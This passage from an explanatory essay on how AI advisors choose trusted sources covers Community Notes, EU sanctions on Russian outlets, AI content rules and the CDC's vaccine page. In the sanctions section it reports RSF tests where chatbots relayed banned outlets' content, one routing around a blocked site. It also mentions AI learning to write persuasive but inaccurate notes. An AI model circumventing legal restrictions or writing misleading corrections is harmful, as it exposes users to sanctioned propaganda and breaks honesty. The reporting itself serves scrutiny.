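| Note 2 | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.15 | 0.45 |

For note 2, the formula gives 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1.00 for camp A and 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.10 for camp B, which match the ratings. A simple vote would put note 2 slightly ahead. The formula attributes most of its support to camp A's viewpoint, so note 1 passes and note 2 fails. (The real software also penalises large values, so its numbers would differ, and X has since added further models.)

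The quality score measures agreement across viewpoints, not truth, so a false note will pass if both camps like it, and a true note may fail if it offends one of them. Still, the notes that pass seem to be quite accurate. In JAMA, Allen and colleagues (2024) examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate.

Coverage and speed are bigger problems. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes were never published. Some of those were surely bad notes or duplicates, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of useful corrections went unpublished. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the fall was only about 12%, because much of the sharing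 happened before the note appeared.

X began letting AI systems write notes in July 2025, but people still decide which ones appear. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, support this division of labour but warn that an AI could learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. AI writers can also add notes without adding raters. If the number of notes doubles and the amount of rating stays the same, each note gets half as many ratings on average and may take longer to appear.

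A similar approach could work for choosing sources. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. But many participants distrusted sites they didn't know, so this method could put accurate outlets that are small or new at a disadvantage.

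### Russian outlets under EU sanctions

Governments can ban a source. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU made it illegal to host or broadcast content from listed Russian and Belarusian outlets to EU audiences, as Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) explains. By March 2026, the sanctions covered at least 17 Russian media entities and 69 people, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

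In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested whether chatbots would get around the ban by asking them for news from outlets such as RT and Sputnik. According to The Insider, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full summaries with headlines, links and extracts, and didn't consistently mention the sanctions. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some of the chatbots had come across web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

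ABC Color's *ChatGPT, Gemini y otros chatbots permiten acceder a medios rusos sancionados* (2026) describes what the others did. Mistral's Vibe couldn't open Sputnik's site, so it found Sputnik's posts on a Russian social network instead. Gemini refused to provide links at first but later complied. Only Meta AI refused every time, which RSF takes as proof that chatbots can comply with the rules. (ABC Color lists seven chatbots, while Euronews counts six.)

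RSF sent its requests in French from Paris and named the outlets it wanted. Some prompts also asked for another route if a site was blocked. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* points out that the test therefore can't show how often ordinary users see this material. OpenAI told RSF it was examining the findings, and Anthropic said it was reviewing its web search. RSF wants the Commission to investigate ChatGPT, but no court has yet ruled that these answers break the law.

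Questions that don't name an outlet give a better idea of ordinary use. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, but the figure was just over 10% for neutrally worded questions, according to Maristany de las Casas. The rate also varied by topic. The Insider reports 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, and 10% or less for questions about war crimes or refugees. A citation doesn't necessarily spread a falsehood, since a chatbot may cite the Kremlin to report what the Kremlin said.

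The British think tank Demos tested AI models with prompts based on 50 claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 16.6% endorsed the organisation's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that a source was under sanctions. Some of the models were small or older, and OpenAI said it had since retired its tested model.

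A sanctions list has an advantage over a company's private ranking because elected governments approve it, the public can read it, and outlets can challenge it in court. But a less democratic government could use the same power against its critics. A chatbot that refuses every request for a sanctioned outlet's content also can't help a historian or journalist who wants to know what RT is telling its audience. With a clear label, readers would know what they were reading, but relaying the content might still be illegal.

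### Rules on what a model may say

Some governments regulate the answers as well as the outlets. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that endangers national security or undermines the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must sample a source before collecting training text from it and reject it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. The categories include fraud and violence, which most people would want to exclude, but also political speech, so a source can fail for accurately reporting something the government wants to suppress. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, has declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

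President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, uses the US government's power as a customer by telling agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. First, a model should be truthful, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Second, it should be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour.

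The order doesn't bind companies that sell only to the public, and any customer can reasonably set conditions for what it buys. It also lets a company meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its instructions to the model, which would help outsiders see its policy on sources. But the government names one ideology as a distortion while requiring neutrality. A company may also find it cheaper to sell everyone the version that federal buyers prefer, which would extend the order's influence beyond the government.

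### When an official source departs from the evidence

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccines and autism, which had said that vaccines don't cause autism. The new version said that this "is not an evidence-based claim", because studies hadn't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The old statement remained as a heading, with a note attributing its presence to an agreement with a senator.

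Many developers would have put the CDC on a list of trusted sites. If a hospital's advisor copied the pages on its list every night, it could have started giving the new answer the next morning, with a correct citation, without anyone at the hospital deciding to change its advice. The answer would have passed every automatic check against its source.

The revision didn't follow a new body of research showing a link between vaccines and autism. Studies of hundreds of thousands of children had found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A Danish study of 1.2 million children, published in 2025, found no increase in autism with greater exposure to aluminium from vaccines in the first two years. In December 2025 a World Health Organization committee reviewed the evidence and reaffirmed that vaccines don't cause autism.

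The new wording also depends on a standard that no study can meet, which is to rule out every possible effect. If a study estimates that autism is 7% less common among vaccinated children, with a margin of error from 15% less to 2% more, it does not rule out an increase of up to 2%. By the CDC's new standard, no one could ever say that anything is safe. A careful answer would instead give the largest effect the studies could have missed.

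An advisor could handle this by asking what the source is an authority on. The CDC's page is the best source for what the CDC says, just as the pension office's page is for its own rules. But the CDC's page on vaccines and autism summarizes research, and anyone can compare that summary with the studies. So the advisor should say that large studies have found no link, and add that the CDC has said otherwise on its page since November 2025. It shouldn't silently keep using an old copy, because a parent who opened the CDC's site would find the opposite and might stop trusting the advisor.

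Someone still has to decide what the scientific consensus is. That consensus can be wrong, and an official body may sometimes be the first to correct it. The advisor can look for signs of a real correction, such as new data, a published review and agreement from experts in other countries who examined the evidence themselves. Other US government pages that repeat the CDC's wording wouldn't count as separate confirmation. Developers could also have a person review any trusted page that reverses an important claim before the advisor uses that page. This would delay some genuine corrections by a day or so, which could matter for a drug recall but would do little harm for most medical advice.

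### Public broadcasters and publicly run services

Public institutions might set a better policy than companies or ministers. In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news. In a narrower formal request to a United Nations meeting, it asked governments to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in their AI rules, according to Advanced Television. Public broadcasters have editors, corrections policies and a duty to serve everyone, so they are sensible candidates.

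But the EBU represents those broadcasters, so it would benefit from the status it requests. Not all state-funded broadcasters are independent, and a government that controlled one could use the status to put its own account of events into every chatbot's answers. Countries would need to make the status depend on independence and accuracy, with regular outside checks, instead of granting it to a type of institution.

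A government could also run the advisor itself. GOV.UK Chat does this, but only for the government's own guidance. Switzerland has instead funded an underlying model, Apertus, an open model that universities released in 2025. Its developers documented the training data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. A wider proposal is a public knowledge service that would let any company's model search a collection from libraries, statistics offices, universities and broadcasters.

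Such a service could pay for sources that advertising doesn't support, such as reference works in small languages, and could publish its reasons for including or excluding each source. It would need steady funding and protection from ministers. The CDC page is a warning, because the agency had the expertise and reputation that such a service would rely on. A service with many contributing institutions would be harder to redirect than one run by a single ministry, especially if some contributors were abroad.

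### One list, several lists or the user's choice

Everyone could use one shared list of trusted sources, several organisations could compete with different lists, or users could choose sources for themselves. A shared list is attractive mainly because its makers can spend a lot on checking. The main danger is that interested parties could capture it, as they can capture certifiers.

Suppose any list has a 10% chance of capture over a decade, and that five lists have equal numbers of users and face independent risks:

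| Invented example | One list | Five lists |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users with a captured list | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one list is captured | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that everyone has a captured list | 10% | 0.001% |

In this example, competition makes it far less likely that everyone is misled at once, though it doesn't reduce the average number of people affected. People can also notice a captured list because its answers differ from the others'. The benefit shrinks if one government or owner can pressure all five organisations. With only a fifth of the users each, the organisations may also have less money for checking, so their lists could be less accurate.

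New competitors need data as well as money. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data, including rankings and click rates, with rival search engines and AI companies. Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals* (2026) reports that Google has challenged the order in court, citing users' privacy. If the order stands, Google will begin sharing the data by January 2027. Click data could help rivals build better rankings, but it could also lead them to copy how Google ranks sources.

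User choice already exists in a limited form. Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people pick the sites they want to see more often, and its use grew sevenfold in 2026, according to etailment. User choice is the hardest arrangement for anyone to take over completely, but its accuracy depends on each user's judgement. People may choose sources that agree with them, so two users could get different answers to the same factual question.

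The CDC case shows how the three arrangements would differ. With one shared list that included the CDC as a trusted source, every advisor might have changed its answer overnight. With several lists, only some advisors would have changed their answers, and a parent who consulted two of them could have found that they disagreed. If users had chosen the sources, people who already doubted vaccines could have kept the CDC's page and dropped the studies, while others did the reverse.

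An advisor could combine these arrangements by type of question. Whether to raise the pension age depends partly on values, so users could choose whose commentary they see on it. On whether a vaccine causes autism, the advisor could show the main research findings whatever sources the user prefers, and let several independent bodies check its summary of them. Someone would still have to decide which questions belong in which group, and that decision should be as public as the source list.
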